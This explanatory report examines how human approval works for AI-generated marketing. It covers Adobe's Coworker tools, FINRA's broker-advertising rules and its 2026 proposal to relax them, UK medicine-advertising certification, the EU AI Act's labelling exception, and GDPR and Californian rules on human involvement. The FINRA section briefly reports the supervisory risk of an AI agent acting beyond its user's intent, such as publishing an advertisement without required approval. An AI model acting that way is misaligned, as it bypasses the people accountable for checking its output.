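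Adobe's *About Coworker Chat* describes a system that plans the work, carries it out across the company's programs and then "brings the finished work back to you for approval". "You" is the employee who typed the request, who may be the maker rather than the approver, so waiting for "your approval" doesn't guarantee that a second person will look at the work. This is fine for a draft, since nobody outside the company has seen it.

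Coworker Chat may be able to go beyond drafts, depending on what the user asks it to launch. Adobe's *Journey Optimizer AI capabilities in CX Coworker* lists building a journey, setting its start date and replacing the text of a message in an existing campaign, but not publishing a journey. According to Adobe's *Permission levels*, the "Manage journeys" permission needed to create a journey does not include the right to publish it. Adobe's *CX Enterprise Coworker Trial* adds that users can only take actions they already have permission to take in the underlying programs. The functions for orchestrated campaigns that Adobe announced in November 2026 find and display campaigns but do not launch them.

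But an employee can describe a loyalty challenge, a promotion that rewards customers for doing something, and publish it without leaving Coworker Chat. One of Adobe's examples offers 200 extra points to people who visit a shop and buy a matcha drink every day for a week. Journey Optimizer's approval policies apply to journeys and campaigns, so they may not cover loyalty challenges, even though a challenge commits the company to giving out rewards. Coworker can also submit a fragment for publication, and Adobe advises users to review it first.

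In Adobe's training material, *Get started with Coworker Chat in Playground* invites the user to take a fictional bank from raw data to "a live campaign" entirely through conversation. This seems inconsistent with the list of functions, unless the user publishes the campaign at some point in the exercise. The list and the permissions are better evidence of what the product does, because customers use them to configure it.

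Adobe planned to let the version for small teams send up to 5,000 emails a month, and now advertises a "ready-to-launch campaign" in minutes (Adobe). The release notes for this version up to mid-November 2026 list only improvements and fixes. If it still has no launch button, its users have to send their emails with another program, and the approval gate has to be in that program.

### Impact and risk on the approval screen

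The approver in Journey Optimizer can see what the message contains and who should receive it. Adobe's instructions for approvers don't mention a forecast of the campaign's results or a list of what could go wrong, and they don't include Coworker's estimate of the audience's reach among the things to check. Bloomreach's brief includes an "expected business outcome", but its examples are aims without numbers, such as increasing repeat purchases, so an approver can't tell how many extra orders the campaign should bring in.

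Adobe's *Journey Agent* could reveal some of the risks, because a user can ask it whether a journey's audience or schedule overlaps with another journey's. But an approver who doesn't think to ask will not learn that the same customers are about to receive three promotions in one week. It would be easy to run this check on every submission and include the result in the approval request. Adobe lists "fatigue analysis" as unsupported, and says its tool for writing journey messages doesn't check their quality or their fit with the brand.

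Journey Optimizer can also simulate a journey before launch by running generated customers through each branch, and Adobe says that users can receive proof messages during the simulation. This should catch a dead-end branch or a greeting with a missing name, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong rule. If the rule treats having an account as consent, a simulated customer with an account will complete the journey and the test will appear successful. Adobe tells users to check that the rules Coworker writes use the right fields and values. This is the most consequential check, and the person doing it may not know what the fields mean.

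When a journey comes back after changes, the approver can use Coworker to compare two versions and get a summary of changes to its steps, branches and properties. Adobe added instructions for this in November 2026. As with the overlap check, the approver has to request the comparison.

The shop's approver could therefore open the win-back email, confirm the 15% discount and read the name of the segment. The approver would have to ask someone else or work it out to learn how many of the 100,000 people have no recorded consent, or how many extra orders would pay for the discount.

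## Named sign-off before use: financial and medicine advertising

Journey Optimizer lets each company decide which campaigns need approval and who can give it. In some industries, a regulator or trade code sets these rules instead. A brokerage firm in the United States must have a licensed supervisor approve most of its advertising to the public before using it, and a drug company in Britain needs the signature of a doctor or pharmacist. Both requirements are older than generative AI. The American regulator now proposes to relax its rule, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated material.

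### What a broker's supervisor must approve

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts a firm's written messages by who receives them. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, a category that includes almost all advertising to the public. A message that reaches 25 or fewer in that period is correspondence, and one that goes only to institutions, such as governments or large pension plans, is an institutional communication.

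A firm must have "an appropriately qualified registered principal" approve each retail communication before using it. A registered principal is a supervisor who holds the FINRA registration for that role. If a broker tests six variants of an email on a few thousand customers each, the principal has to approve all six.

The firm has more freedom with its other messages. It can write its own procedures for reviewing what it sends to institutions, and these can let some messages go out unreviewed if the firm trains its staff, checks that they follow the procedures and keeps evidence of both. It supervises correspondence under a separate rule. Some retail communications also need no prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums and anything that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services.

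The threshold of 25 people works less well when software can write a different message for everyone. Suppose a broker's AI writes 5,000 versions of an email about a fund and sends each version to 20 customers. Under a literal reading of the rule, every version is correspondence, so none needs a principal's approval, even though the campaign reaches 100,000 people. FINRA might well count versions that differ by a few words as one communication, but somebody would still have to decide how different two emails must be to count separately.

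The principal has to judge whether an advertisement is fair and balanced, and whether it exaggerates or leaves out something important. The rule also requires firms to consider the nature of the audience, so the principal needs to know who will receive an email as well as what it says. An email about a risky fund might be acceptable for experienced traders but misleading for people opening their first account.

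### What the broker keeps

Under Rule 2210, a broker must keep a copy of each retail communication, with the dates of its first and last use, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. If no principal approved it beforehand, the broker must record who prepared or distributed it. The broker must also record the source of any statistical table, chart, graph or other illustration. A broker that follows the rule can at least produce the advertisement and name the person who approved it, even if the planning messages are gone, as they were at Starbucks Korea.

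The list covers charts and tables but doesn't mention numbers in ordinary sentences, such as the one in Google's claim about gouda. It also leaves out the recipients. If a broker repeated Sky Betting's mistake and emailed people who had asked not to be contacted, its file could contain everything on the list and still not show the mistake. The rule also doesn't require the firm to record what the principal looked at or sent back.

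Firms must also file some advertisements with FINRA, whose staff review them, and two of the filing rules would suit AI-generated campaigns. A firm that files the storyboard of a television advertisement must later file the finished film too, since the film can contain things that the storyboard didn't. A firm that has already filed a template does not have to refile an advertisement built on it if the firm has updated only the statistics or certain factual passages. The second rule limits which parts of a template may change without refiling, and KFC's alerts apparently had no such limit.

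### M1 Finance's influencers

In March 2024 FINRA fined the broker M1 Finance $850,000 over advertising that no principal had approved. Between January 2020 and April 2023, M1 paid about 1,700 social media influencers to promote it, with a flat fee for each customer who opened and funded an account through their links. FINRA counted more than 39,400 of these accounts, so the fine was about $22 per account.

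One influencer told followers that they could repay a margin loan, which is secured on the customer's investments, at any time because there was "no set time period". But a broker can require more security at any time, and can sell the customer's investments without contacting them first. To someone who doesn't know how margin loans work, the influencer's claim sounds like ordinary reassurance. A principal who supervises margin lending would probably have questioned it, which is the best argument for requiring a qualified approver instead of just a second reader.

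M1 had not reviewed the posts before use or kept copies of them, and it had no reasonable system for supervising them. The posts bypassed approval, as at KFC. M1 had given the influencers graphics and a "Welcome Guide" that described the features they could mention. Even if a principal had approved the guide, that approval would not have covered what 1,700 people then wrote, just as approving an AI system's instructions doesn't cover the emails it writes from them.

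M1 settled without admitting or denying the charges. According to the law firm Troutman, M1 now requires a principal to review and approve influencers' posts before use, and has a system for keeping the posts.

### FINRA's plan to relax the rule

On 9 July 2026 FINRA proposed to end the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication the present rule covers. Under the proposal in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), each firm would write procedures that determine which categories need approval before use. A firm that no longer approved everything in advance would have to train its staff, check that they followed the procedures and keep evidence, much as firms already do for messages to institutions. The standards for content would stay the same. FINRA took comments until 11 September, and the present rule applies until a change takes effect.

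The proposal gives firms an open-ended list of eight factors to consider. They include the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the message, whether it recommends an investment, whether it contains performance figures, how the firm will distribute it, and whether the firm has had trouble with similar messages before. These factors are better guides to risk than most of the conditions an administrator can set in Journey Optimizer. The list does not explicitly include the number of recipients or the vulnerability of the audience, but a firm could consider them under distribution or under the factor for messages tailored to a specific audience.

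On social media, the present rule requires prior approval for static content, such as a profile page, but not for interactive content, such as a conversation. FINRA gives two main reasons for the change. It says the two kinds of content have become harder to tell apart, because a post that only its author can edit may still attract comments and shares in real time. It also argues that the distinction has little to do with risk, since an unqualified influencer can mislead people in either kind of post.

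The other reason is AI. The rule is hard to apply to AI-generated messages because the standard depends on how widely the firm distributes a message and whether it promotes anything. FINRA says speed and volume make this harder. Some commenters also told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal is "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to review and approve advertising. A firm whose software can check 5,000 messages in an hour would indeed save little time if a person had to approve each one. But the potential time savings don't show that the software's check is as good as the principal's, and a firm that sends advertisements faster can also reach more customers with a bad one before anybody notices.

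The proposal would let firms shift some of their scrutiny from individual messages to the AI tool. When a firm writes its procedures for AI-generated advertising, it could consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI system. FINRA says generative AI can be part of a reasonable system of supervision if the firm vets, tests and monitors it. This may be the only practical approach for a system that writes thousands of low-risk messages a day. However, a person who tests a tool in March has not seen what it writes in June, when it may be using a new model or describing a new product.

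M1 would probably have broken the proposed rule too, because it had no reasonable procedures for its influencers. The proposal would let a firm choose which posts to approve in advance, but the firm would need written procedures and evidence that it followed them.

FINRA is considering another change that could make the principal's job harder. At present, with a few exceptions, an advertisement may not predict how an investment will perform, so a principal can strike out a forecast. In February 2026 FINRA filed a proposal with the SEC to bring its treatment of projections closer to the rules for investment advisers. If the change lets firms use more projections, principals will have to judge whether a forecast is reasonable.

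A further problem is that AI agents, which can take actions as well as write, could send an advertisement without anyone deciding to. FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual report on supervision, and the law firm Debevoise notes in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that the report discusses the risks of agents for the first time. Deschamps Marquis explains in *FINRA's 2026 Report Addresses Emerging Trends and Current Practices* that one of those risks is an agent acting beyond what its user intended. If an agent published an advertisement without the required approval from a principal, the firm would be responsible, because FINRA holds firms to the same rules whether a person or an AI system produced the text.

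Firms also have to keep AI-generated messages, including a chatbot's answers to customers. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, advises firms to test their AI tools regularly and monitor prompts and outputs. A saved prompt would help an investigator tell whether a false claim came from the employee or the software. The firm will have that prompt only if the employee used a tool it monitors, so Debevoise suggests that firms provide approved tools to give staff less reason to use others.

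### Who may certify a medicine advertisement

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug industry's trade body, publishes a code of practice that covers the promotion of prescription medicines. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) administers the code and rules on complaints. The current edition dates from 2024, and the PMCPA expects the main work on any update to happen in 2027.

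ABPI (2024) forbids a company to issue promotional material until one person, the signatory, has certified its final form. The signatory must be a UK-registered doctor or pharmacist, or a dentist if the product is only for dental use. The signatory must also know the product and the code, and must not be the person responsible for developing the material. In Journey Optimizer, the rule against approving one's own material is an optional setting.

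Companies must give the signatories' names and qualifications in advance to the PMCPA and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), so a marketing team can't appoint a more lenient approver just before launch.

In the certificate, the signatory states that they have examined the final form and believe that it complies with the advertising regulations and the code, that it is not inconsistent with the medicine's licence and official product summary, and that it presents the facts fairly and truthfully. Rule 2210, by contrast, requires a broker to record only a name and a date. A signatory who approves a leaflet without opening it has signed a false statement about what they did, which may make a busy pharmacist more reluctant to skip the check. They can still be honestly mistaken about whether the leaflet complies, since they certify only that they believe it does.

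The code requires the final form because small changes can alter what a reader takes in. A designer who shortens a page might push the side effects below a large picture without changing a word. When a company prints material it certified electronically, someone must examine the printed version and sign it before use. The code allows this second person to be someone with proofreading skills rather than a doctor or pharmacist, since the task is to compare two versions. This saves the expert's time for the medical claims.

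Under this rule, a slogan added after certification, like the late one at Starbucks Korea, would create a new item that needed a new certificate. Material that stays in use also needs recertifying at least every two years, even if it is unchanged, because the evidence about the medicine may have changed.

The company must keep the certificate and the certified material for at least three years after the last use. It must also keep a record of who received the material, how the company sent it and when it first went out. A broker's file under Rule 2210 need not say who received the advertisement. The MHRA can ask for details of an advertisement of any age, but the company need only keep the certificate for those three years, so it might have to answer for an old advertisement without being able to show who signed it.

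Websites and other changing content are harder to certify because they have no single final form. Under the code, the content must comply as a standalone item, and the company should consider the context in which it appears but need not certify every possible combination. If a web page uses one of five openings, one of four claims and one of six pictures, a signatory could examine 15 pieces instead of 120 possible pages. But a page could still put an opening about severe asthma above a claim that a trial supported only for mild asthma, and a signatory who approved each piece separately might never have seen the two together.

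An AI system that writes new text for each visitor doesn't fit this arrangement, because the signatory has no finished pieces to examine. A drug company could use AI to draft the pieces and let software choose among them after certification. But if the software rewrote a claim, the signatory would not have certified the new version.

### An uncertified email and a broken link

The final-form rule protects material only if somebody recognises it as promotional. In PMCPA's *CASE/0665/07/25 and CASE/0683/08/25*, an agency working for the drug company Cipla emailed a manager responsible for medicines on 8 July 2025, offering the National Health Service a rebate on an inhaler called Bibecfo. The agency normally used standard templates, but this time an employee added that switching to Bibecfo would save money with "no compromise on clinical efficacy".

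Cipla regarded the rebate scheme as a financial arrangement outside the code, so it did not have the email certified. After two complaints, one from a competitor, Cipla acknowledged that the email was promotional, that the company had broken the certification rule, and that the email lacked information required in medicine advertisements. The manager had agreed to receive emails about rebates, but that consent did not cover promotion of a medicine. Adding one claim to the email had therefore made both the review and the consent inadequate.

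It is less certain that certification would have removed the claim. Cipla defended it as accurate because the MHRA had approved Bibecfo as therapeutically equivalent to the original inhaler. A signatory at the company might have reasoned the same way. The PMCPA nevertheless ruled that the email contained misleading and unsubstantiated claims.

Cipla's mistake resembles the problem with tagging campaigns "high-risk", where the people least likely to notice a risk decide whether anyone reviews the campaign. The company promised to certify promotional material about its rebates, but somebody will still have to recognise which material is promotional. It would be safer to have a signatory look at every rebate template that names a medicine and to stop the agency's staff from editing the wording afterwards.

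An approval can also become out of date even if nobody changes the approved item. PMCPA's *CASE/0677/07/25* (2025) concerns a Pfizer banner advertisement for the medicine Mylotarg on a medical education website. Pfizer updated the link to the medicine's prescribing information but did not withdraw and update the banner, so the banner's link no longer worked. Software that tested the link every day would have found the fault. Locking the banner after approval would not have prevented it, because the change happened elsewhere.

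The same banner gave the medicine's non-proprietary name in small grey type on a white background, which the PMCPA found hard to read. The ruling lists no breach of the certification rule, so a signatory had presumably approved the banner. If the type looked the same at that point, the review also failed to catch the problem.

The drug company Theramex had a larger problem with outdated information. A group of its employees complained that prescribing information for some products had not changed since 2019, and that the company had not acted when they raised this internally. Fierce Pharma's *UK marketing watchdog slams Theramex for 'wholly unacceptable' compliance failings* reports that Theramex defended its reviews of two products but admitted that one update had taken a year. The PMCPA found "a systemic failure in compliance oversight". Signatories and two-year renewals are evidently not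 enough if a company doesn't act on concerns its staff raise.

Theramex then withdrew from the PMCPA's authority before the appeal board could decide on further sanctions. According to Fierce Pharma's *Theramex exits self-regulatory body after 'systemic' compliance failures*, the board publicly reprimanded the company and will require an audit if it wants to return. The certification rule in the ABPI code binds only companies that accept the code, but the medicines regulator's powers don't depend on membership.

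### AI checks before the signature

A drug company can have AI software check a draft before the signatory sees it. Veeva, which sells PromoMats, a program for managing the review of medicine advertising, is among the companies offering AI agents for this work. PMCPA (2025) allows AI to assist with review, but says that AI alone cannot meet requirements such as certification. The pharmacist still has to examine the final form, whatever the software has reported. If a complaint involves AI, the PMCPA's panel may consider how the company governs its use of AI.

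Software should be good at finding omissions. In Cipla's email, it could have flagged that the prescribing information and the instructions for reporting side effects were missing, and that the subject line gave the brand name without the non-proprietary name beside it. In Pfizer's banner, it could have tested the link and measured the contrast of the type. None of these checks requires much medical judgement, and if software does them reliably, the signatory has more time to review the claims.

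Claims are harder to check. The ABPI code prohibits a company from stating without qualification that a medicine is safe. In the code's example, a company may not advertise a medicine by quoting a scientific paper that calls it "safe and effective", even if the quotation reflects the paper's meaning exactly. Software that only compares the quotation with the paper will pass it because the words match. Software that searches for the word "safe" will catch it but will also flag harmless sentences, and a signatory who dismisses 20 harmless warnings may then dismiss a valid one.

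Graphs cause a similar difficulty. Under the code, scales should not leave out zero in a misleading way, and companies should give patient numbers with percentages wherever possible. An AI check can detect that an axis starts at 80, but whether this misleads a doctor depends on what the graph is for and how large a difference would matter to a patient.

Where the check runs matters as much as how well it works. Cipla never sent its email for certification, so software in the certification process would not have caught it. To catch such an email, the check would have to run in the agency's email program, where it could block any message that names a medicine and has no certificate.

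A vendor may plausibly claim that its software shortens reviews, but shorter reviews do not show that the certified material contains fewer errors. Some of the time saved may come from signatories reading less once the software has reported no problems. A useful independent test would give signatories the same drafts with and without the software, include some known errors, and count how many remained after certification. Some of those errors should be ones the software misses, to test whether a report of no problems makes signatories less likely to catch them.

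### Does approval reduce misleading advertising?

Both systems' rules forbid the company to use the material without approval. Unlike an ordinary approval process, they also require an approver with relevant expertise, make that person personally responsible, and keep a record that can be retrieved later. These features could plausibly reduce misleading advertising.

Measuring the effect of prior approval would require comparing similar advertisements with and without it. FINRA has proposed removing the universal requirement for prior approval, but it cites no such study in its economic assessment and asks commenters to supply data. The assessment does include figures on how often approved advertisements still have problems.

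From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use, and found 10% of them noncompliant. Under Rule 2210, a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it. If firms followed that rule, principals had approved about 17,000 communications that did not fully comply. Some of the faults were technical, so these communications were not necessarily all misleading. The figure is still a reason not to treat a principal's signature as proof that a communication is correct.

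The figures do not show that prior approval fails, either, because FINRA does not report how many drafts the principals rejected or corrected before filing. A final noncompliance rate of 10% would be a large improvement if a third of drafts were noncompliant when principals first saw them, but no improvement if the rate was already 10%.

FINRA found that 24% of the 4,501 communications filed before first use were noncompliant, compared with 10% of those filed afterwards. The difference mostly reflects which firms had to file in advance. Firms in their first year, which must file all their widely distributed advertising before use, submitted 1,295 of the 4,501. Of these, 889 (69%) were noncompliant, making up about four-fifths of all the noncompliant communications filed before use. The rate was only 13% for fund advertisements with certain performance rankings or comparisons, which also had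 to be filed before use.

The new firms' advertisements also had to be approved by licensed principals, so that approval evidently doesn't guarantee a good review. Experience with the rules and feedback from FINRA's staff may matter more. The new firms also filed a different mix of advertisements from the other firms, so the 69% can't be attributed to inexperience alone. FINRA takes the figure as evidence that reviewing new firms' advertising is worthwhile. It proposes to start their year of advance filing when they first file instead of when they join, because many wait months before filing anything.

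The rulings on medicine advertising cannot be used to calculate an error rate because they begin with complaints. They leave out bad drafts that a signatory stopped, and they may also miss many bad advertisements that reached doctors but never led to a complaint.

The drawbacks are somewhat easier to see. In 2025 FINRA's staff took an average of 17 business days to review a communication filed before use, down from 40 in 2023. Firms must hold back the fund advertisements with rankings until they have made any changes that FINRA requires, so these advertisements can miss weeks of a campaign. Most advertisements don't have to wait for FINRA's review, though. FINRA's proposal would mainly reduce the time principals take to sign off, but FINRA gives no figure for that.

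Volume is a serious problem for only some firms. The 593 firms that made required filings averaged 299 each over the three years, but half filed eight or fewer. A principal at one of those smaller filers could probably read each filing with care, though filings are only part of what the firms publish. The case for exempting low-risk material is much stronger at a firm that publishes thousands of advertisements, and the proposal would let smaller firms keep requiring approval for everything if they preferred.

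FINRA lacks a comparison of advertisements with and without prior approval, and it could use the change to get one. Some firms could randomly select half of their low-risk advertisements for a principal's approval before use and send out the rest under the new procedures. Reviewers who didn't know which advertisements had been approved in advance could then check both groups for misleading claims. If the approved half were no better, firms could justifiably stop reading those advertisements in advance and have principals spend that time on margin loans.

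## When the law counts a human review as real: the EU and California

Brokers and drug companies need a qualified person's approval before they advertise. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an organisation may publish certain AI-written text without review, but must then tell readers that AI produced it. Data protection rules in the EU and California similarly place fewer duties on a company if its staff really take part in the decisions its software makes about people. Companies therefore have a reason to claim that a person reviewed something, and regulators have had to define what a review involves.

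### Which campaigns need a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires an organisation to disclose that AI has generated or altered a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation does not have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

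The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the rule covers. A text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. It informs the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts, which a very short slogan might not do. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, public health, the environment and consumer safety.

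A health service's page about vaccination and a political party's web page about its tax plans would therefore each need a label or a review. The Commission's own examples include a weather institute's storm warning on social media and a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease.

Most product advertising probably falls outside the rule. The Commission exempts advertisements and product descriptions only if they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An email offering lapsed customers 15% off a jumper would need no label. If the AI adds that the wool is better for the environment, the email might need one. Such a claim may not be enough to bring an advertisement under the rule, because the text must also be published and inform the public. One added claim similarly changed the status of Cipla's rebate email, making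 it a medicine advertisement.

It is also unclear whether a marketing email counts as published. The Commission's examples of published text all appear on websites or social media, and the Commission excludes private correspondence and messages to small closed groups. A segment of 100,000 customers is not small, but it is a fixed list rather than an indeterminate audience. If AI writes a different email for each customer, the company could argue that it has published nothing, though an organisation sending health advice to 100,000 people would be unwise to rely on that argument.

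A company must label a deepfake in an advertisement, such as a convincing AI-generated video of a celebrity, even if an approver has reviewed it. A deepfake is an AI-generated image, recording or video that resembles a real person, object, place or event and could pass as authentic. An approver who knows about the exception for text could easily assume that it covers the whole campaign.

The duty falls on whoever has authority over the use of the AI. If a company commissions an advertisement from an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, the agency, not the company, is responsible for the label under this rule. An agency that relies on its client to review the text needs to know that the review happened, because the agency could be fined if no review took place.

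### What the reviewer has to do

Under the guidelines, human review means someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means an editor or similar person can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power.

The Commission also says it is not enough to check spelling or grammar, have an editorial policy, run an automated review, or approve the text without engaging with its content. In one of its examples, articles reviewed and edited by a second AI system would still need labels if a person then checks only their grammar.

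The Starbucks Korea approvers who never opened the attachment would fail this test, and so would Journey Optimizer's automatic approvals. Someone who read every word might also fail, for lack of expertise. A marketing manager who knows nothing about medicine can confirm that a page about cancer screening is clear and well written, but probably can't tell whether it gives the right age to start.

The exception also ends if AI substantively changes the text after the review. Suppose a doctor approves the screening page, and AI then shortens it for phones and drops the sentence about who should not take the test. The organisation must either have the new version reviewed or label it. The Commission's answer resembles the final-form rule for medicine advertisements.

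However, the Commission's rule on later changes mentions only changes by AI. A colleague who rewrites the same sentence by hand can introduce the same error. An organisation would do better to cancel the approval after any substantive change, which is also easier to automate because the software doesn't have to work out who or what made the change.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also leave open how closely someone must examine each text when there are hundreds. A reviewer who reads 20 of 120 AI-written emails has deliberately examined those 20, but it would be hard to argue that the other 100 have had a human review.

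### What the company has to document

Organisations can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drawn up by independent experts, to help show that they comply with the labelling rules. The final version came out on 10 June. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing from the law firm MLGTS, the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that finding the next day. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

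A signatory that relies on human review must have a written policy. At a minimum, the policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or company with editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures that ensure review before publication. The signatory must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, or for their function, if these aren't already public. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

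The code explicitly does not require signatories to record each review, though they may note what kind of review a text received or what the AI contributed. Brokers and drug companies, by contrast, must keep a record for each item.

This makes the exception easier to use but harder to check. A newspaper that publishes 200 AI-assisted summaries a day might find it burdensome to fill in a form for each one, and a small charity may have one person who reads everything. But the Commission says an editorial policy alone does not count as a review, and the code requires only the policy and its supporting details to be documented. If a regulator asks whether anyone checked a false statement about a vaccine, those documents will show who should have checked it but not whether they did. An organisation that expects this question should keep a record for each text, with the approved version and the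 reviewer's name.

Signing the code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. Organisations that don't sign must show by other means that they follow the law, and the European Commission says they may receive more requests for information. It suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the code.

The labelling duty in Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not delay the labelling duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the only grace period in Article 50 is for companies that supply generative AI, which have until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on the output of systems that were on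 the market before 2 August. A marketing team can't use that extension to delay its own labels.

For text, the deadline applies to the publication date. An organisation need not go back and label a page it published in July 2026, before the deadline. But if AI wrote a page in July and the organisation published it in September, the page needs a label or a proper review.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a small company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

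The label shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. A company could label an unreviewed page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine and comply with Article 50(4), though it might well break other laws. Approvers should therefore still check labeled pages.

### When choosing a segment becomes a decision about people

The AI Act's labelling rule covers what a campaign says, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can also restrict how a company chooses the recipients. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

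A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who always accepts the software's answer. The Article 29 Working Party, then the coordinating body for Europe's data protection regulators, said in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that human involvement must be meaningful, not a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators also tell companies to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when assessing a system's privacy risks.

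Article 22 does not apply to most campaigns because their effect on each person is too small. If software leaves a customer out of a 15% discount on jumpers, the customer loses very little. The regulators give a similar example of a mainstream fashion shop's advertisement aimed at women of a certain age in Brussels.

Credit is different because the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. Suppose a bank's software scores 50,000 customers and picks 8,000 for a loan at 7%. If the other 42,000 can apply for the same loan on the bank's website, the selection mostly determines who hears about it. If only the selected customers can have the loan, and everyone else must pay 19% or go without, the selection comes close to refusing credit to the other 42,000.

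Including someone in an advertisement's audience can also harm them. The regulators warn that someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans may take one out and fall further into debt. They therefore consider both how intrusively an advertiser has profiled people and whether it uses what it knows about their vulnerabilities. Targeting a loan advertisement at people who have recently missed a rent payment would be much more serious than targeting it at people who live in Brussels.

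Approving the bank's segment as a whole probably would not count as human involvement in 50,000 separate decisions. An hour's review would leave less than a tenth of a second per customer. The approver can usefully examine the rule, such as "score above 700", and change it if it looks unfair. But they have not considered the relevant data about any particular person, including the customer whose low score comes from an error in the file.

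In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was making automated decisions when it produced scores that lenders relied on heavily. A bank can't turn such a score into a human judgement by having a marketing manager approve a segment built from it. The manager would need information beyond the score and enough understanding of lending to depart from it.

The bank can let anyone apply for the loan on the same terms and have trained staff reconsider applications that the software rejects. The segment then determines only who receives an email. This approach is easier than reviewing 50,000 people individually because staff examine far fewer cases, and the decision matters more in those cases.

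### California's definition

California's test is in a binding regulation, the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when software replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it by producing an answer that the business uses without human involvement.

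Under these rules, human involvement requires three things of the reviewer. They must know how to interpret the software's output and how to use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse that output along with any other information relevant to the decision. They must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California's definition is close to the European test but more specific about competence. A bank employee might understand loans well without knowing whether a score of 700 means a 2% or a 20% chance of default. Under California's definition, that employee isn't yet a proper reviewer. The requirement would be useful for marketing approvers too, since Coworker's estimate of an audience's reach is little help to someone who doesn't know whether the figure refers to people or email addresses.

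If the reviewer meets the definition, the software falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and the business avoids duties such as telling people about the technology and letting them opt out.

California's rules are much narrower on advertising. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, and they state that advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision. They therefore do not cover the choice of who sees a loan advertisement, even if the audience is people in financial difficulty. European regulators would want to look at the same campaign more closely.

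The exclusion probably doesn't protect a business that labels a lending decision as advertising. If a bank's software decides who can have a loan and then emails those people, the email is an advertisement, but the software has also provided or denied credit. The boundary is less clear for a pre-approved offer if people who weren't sent it can get the same offer by applying. California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the question may never arise for many banks under these rules.

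Neither test sets a minimum reading time or requires the reviewer to disagree occasionally. An employee could have the necessary training, data and authority and still accept every recommendation without thinking. The European test partly addresses this, because regulators ask whether the person has any actual influence on the result.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He found that the policies rely on people for tasks such as judging the accuracy of an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes, which the available evidence suggests people mostly cannot do.

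Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say. If the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee, who may have had little chance of noticing the error. Green therefore doubts that lawmakers can solve the problem by asking for "meaningful" oversight, because people would still lack the abilities it requires.

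He proposes that before adopting the system, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

The first stage would suit marketing software well. Before a company let AI prepare its loan campaigns, it would have to show that its approvers catch wrong segment rules at the volume and speed it expects of them. If the approvers missed most of the errors, the company would have to simplify the campaigns, slow them down or stop using AI for credit marketing. Democratic approval makes less sense for a clothing shop's marketing email. Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid by going elsewhere.

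Other researchers share some of his doubts but draw different conclusions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that for oversight to work, the overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable access to information, self-control and the right intentions. On this view, if an approver fails because the screen hides the segment's rules, the company should improve the screen rather than conclude that people can't oversee AI. A company can provide the power and the information fairly easily, but it will find it harder to ensure that approvers pay attention when they are tired.

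In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a person may be involved to take responsibility, treat someone with dignity or slow the process down, as well as to correct errors. A customer refused a loan, for example, may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. This is a fair argument for oversight that doesn't improve accuracy, but it is less persuasive for a campaign's approver, who never meets the recipients and whose main job is to stop mistakes.

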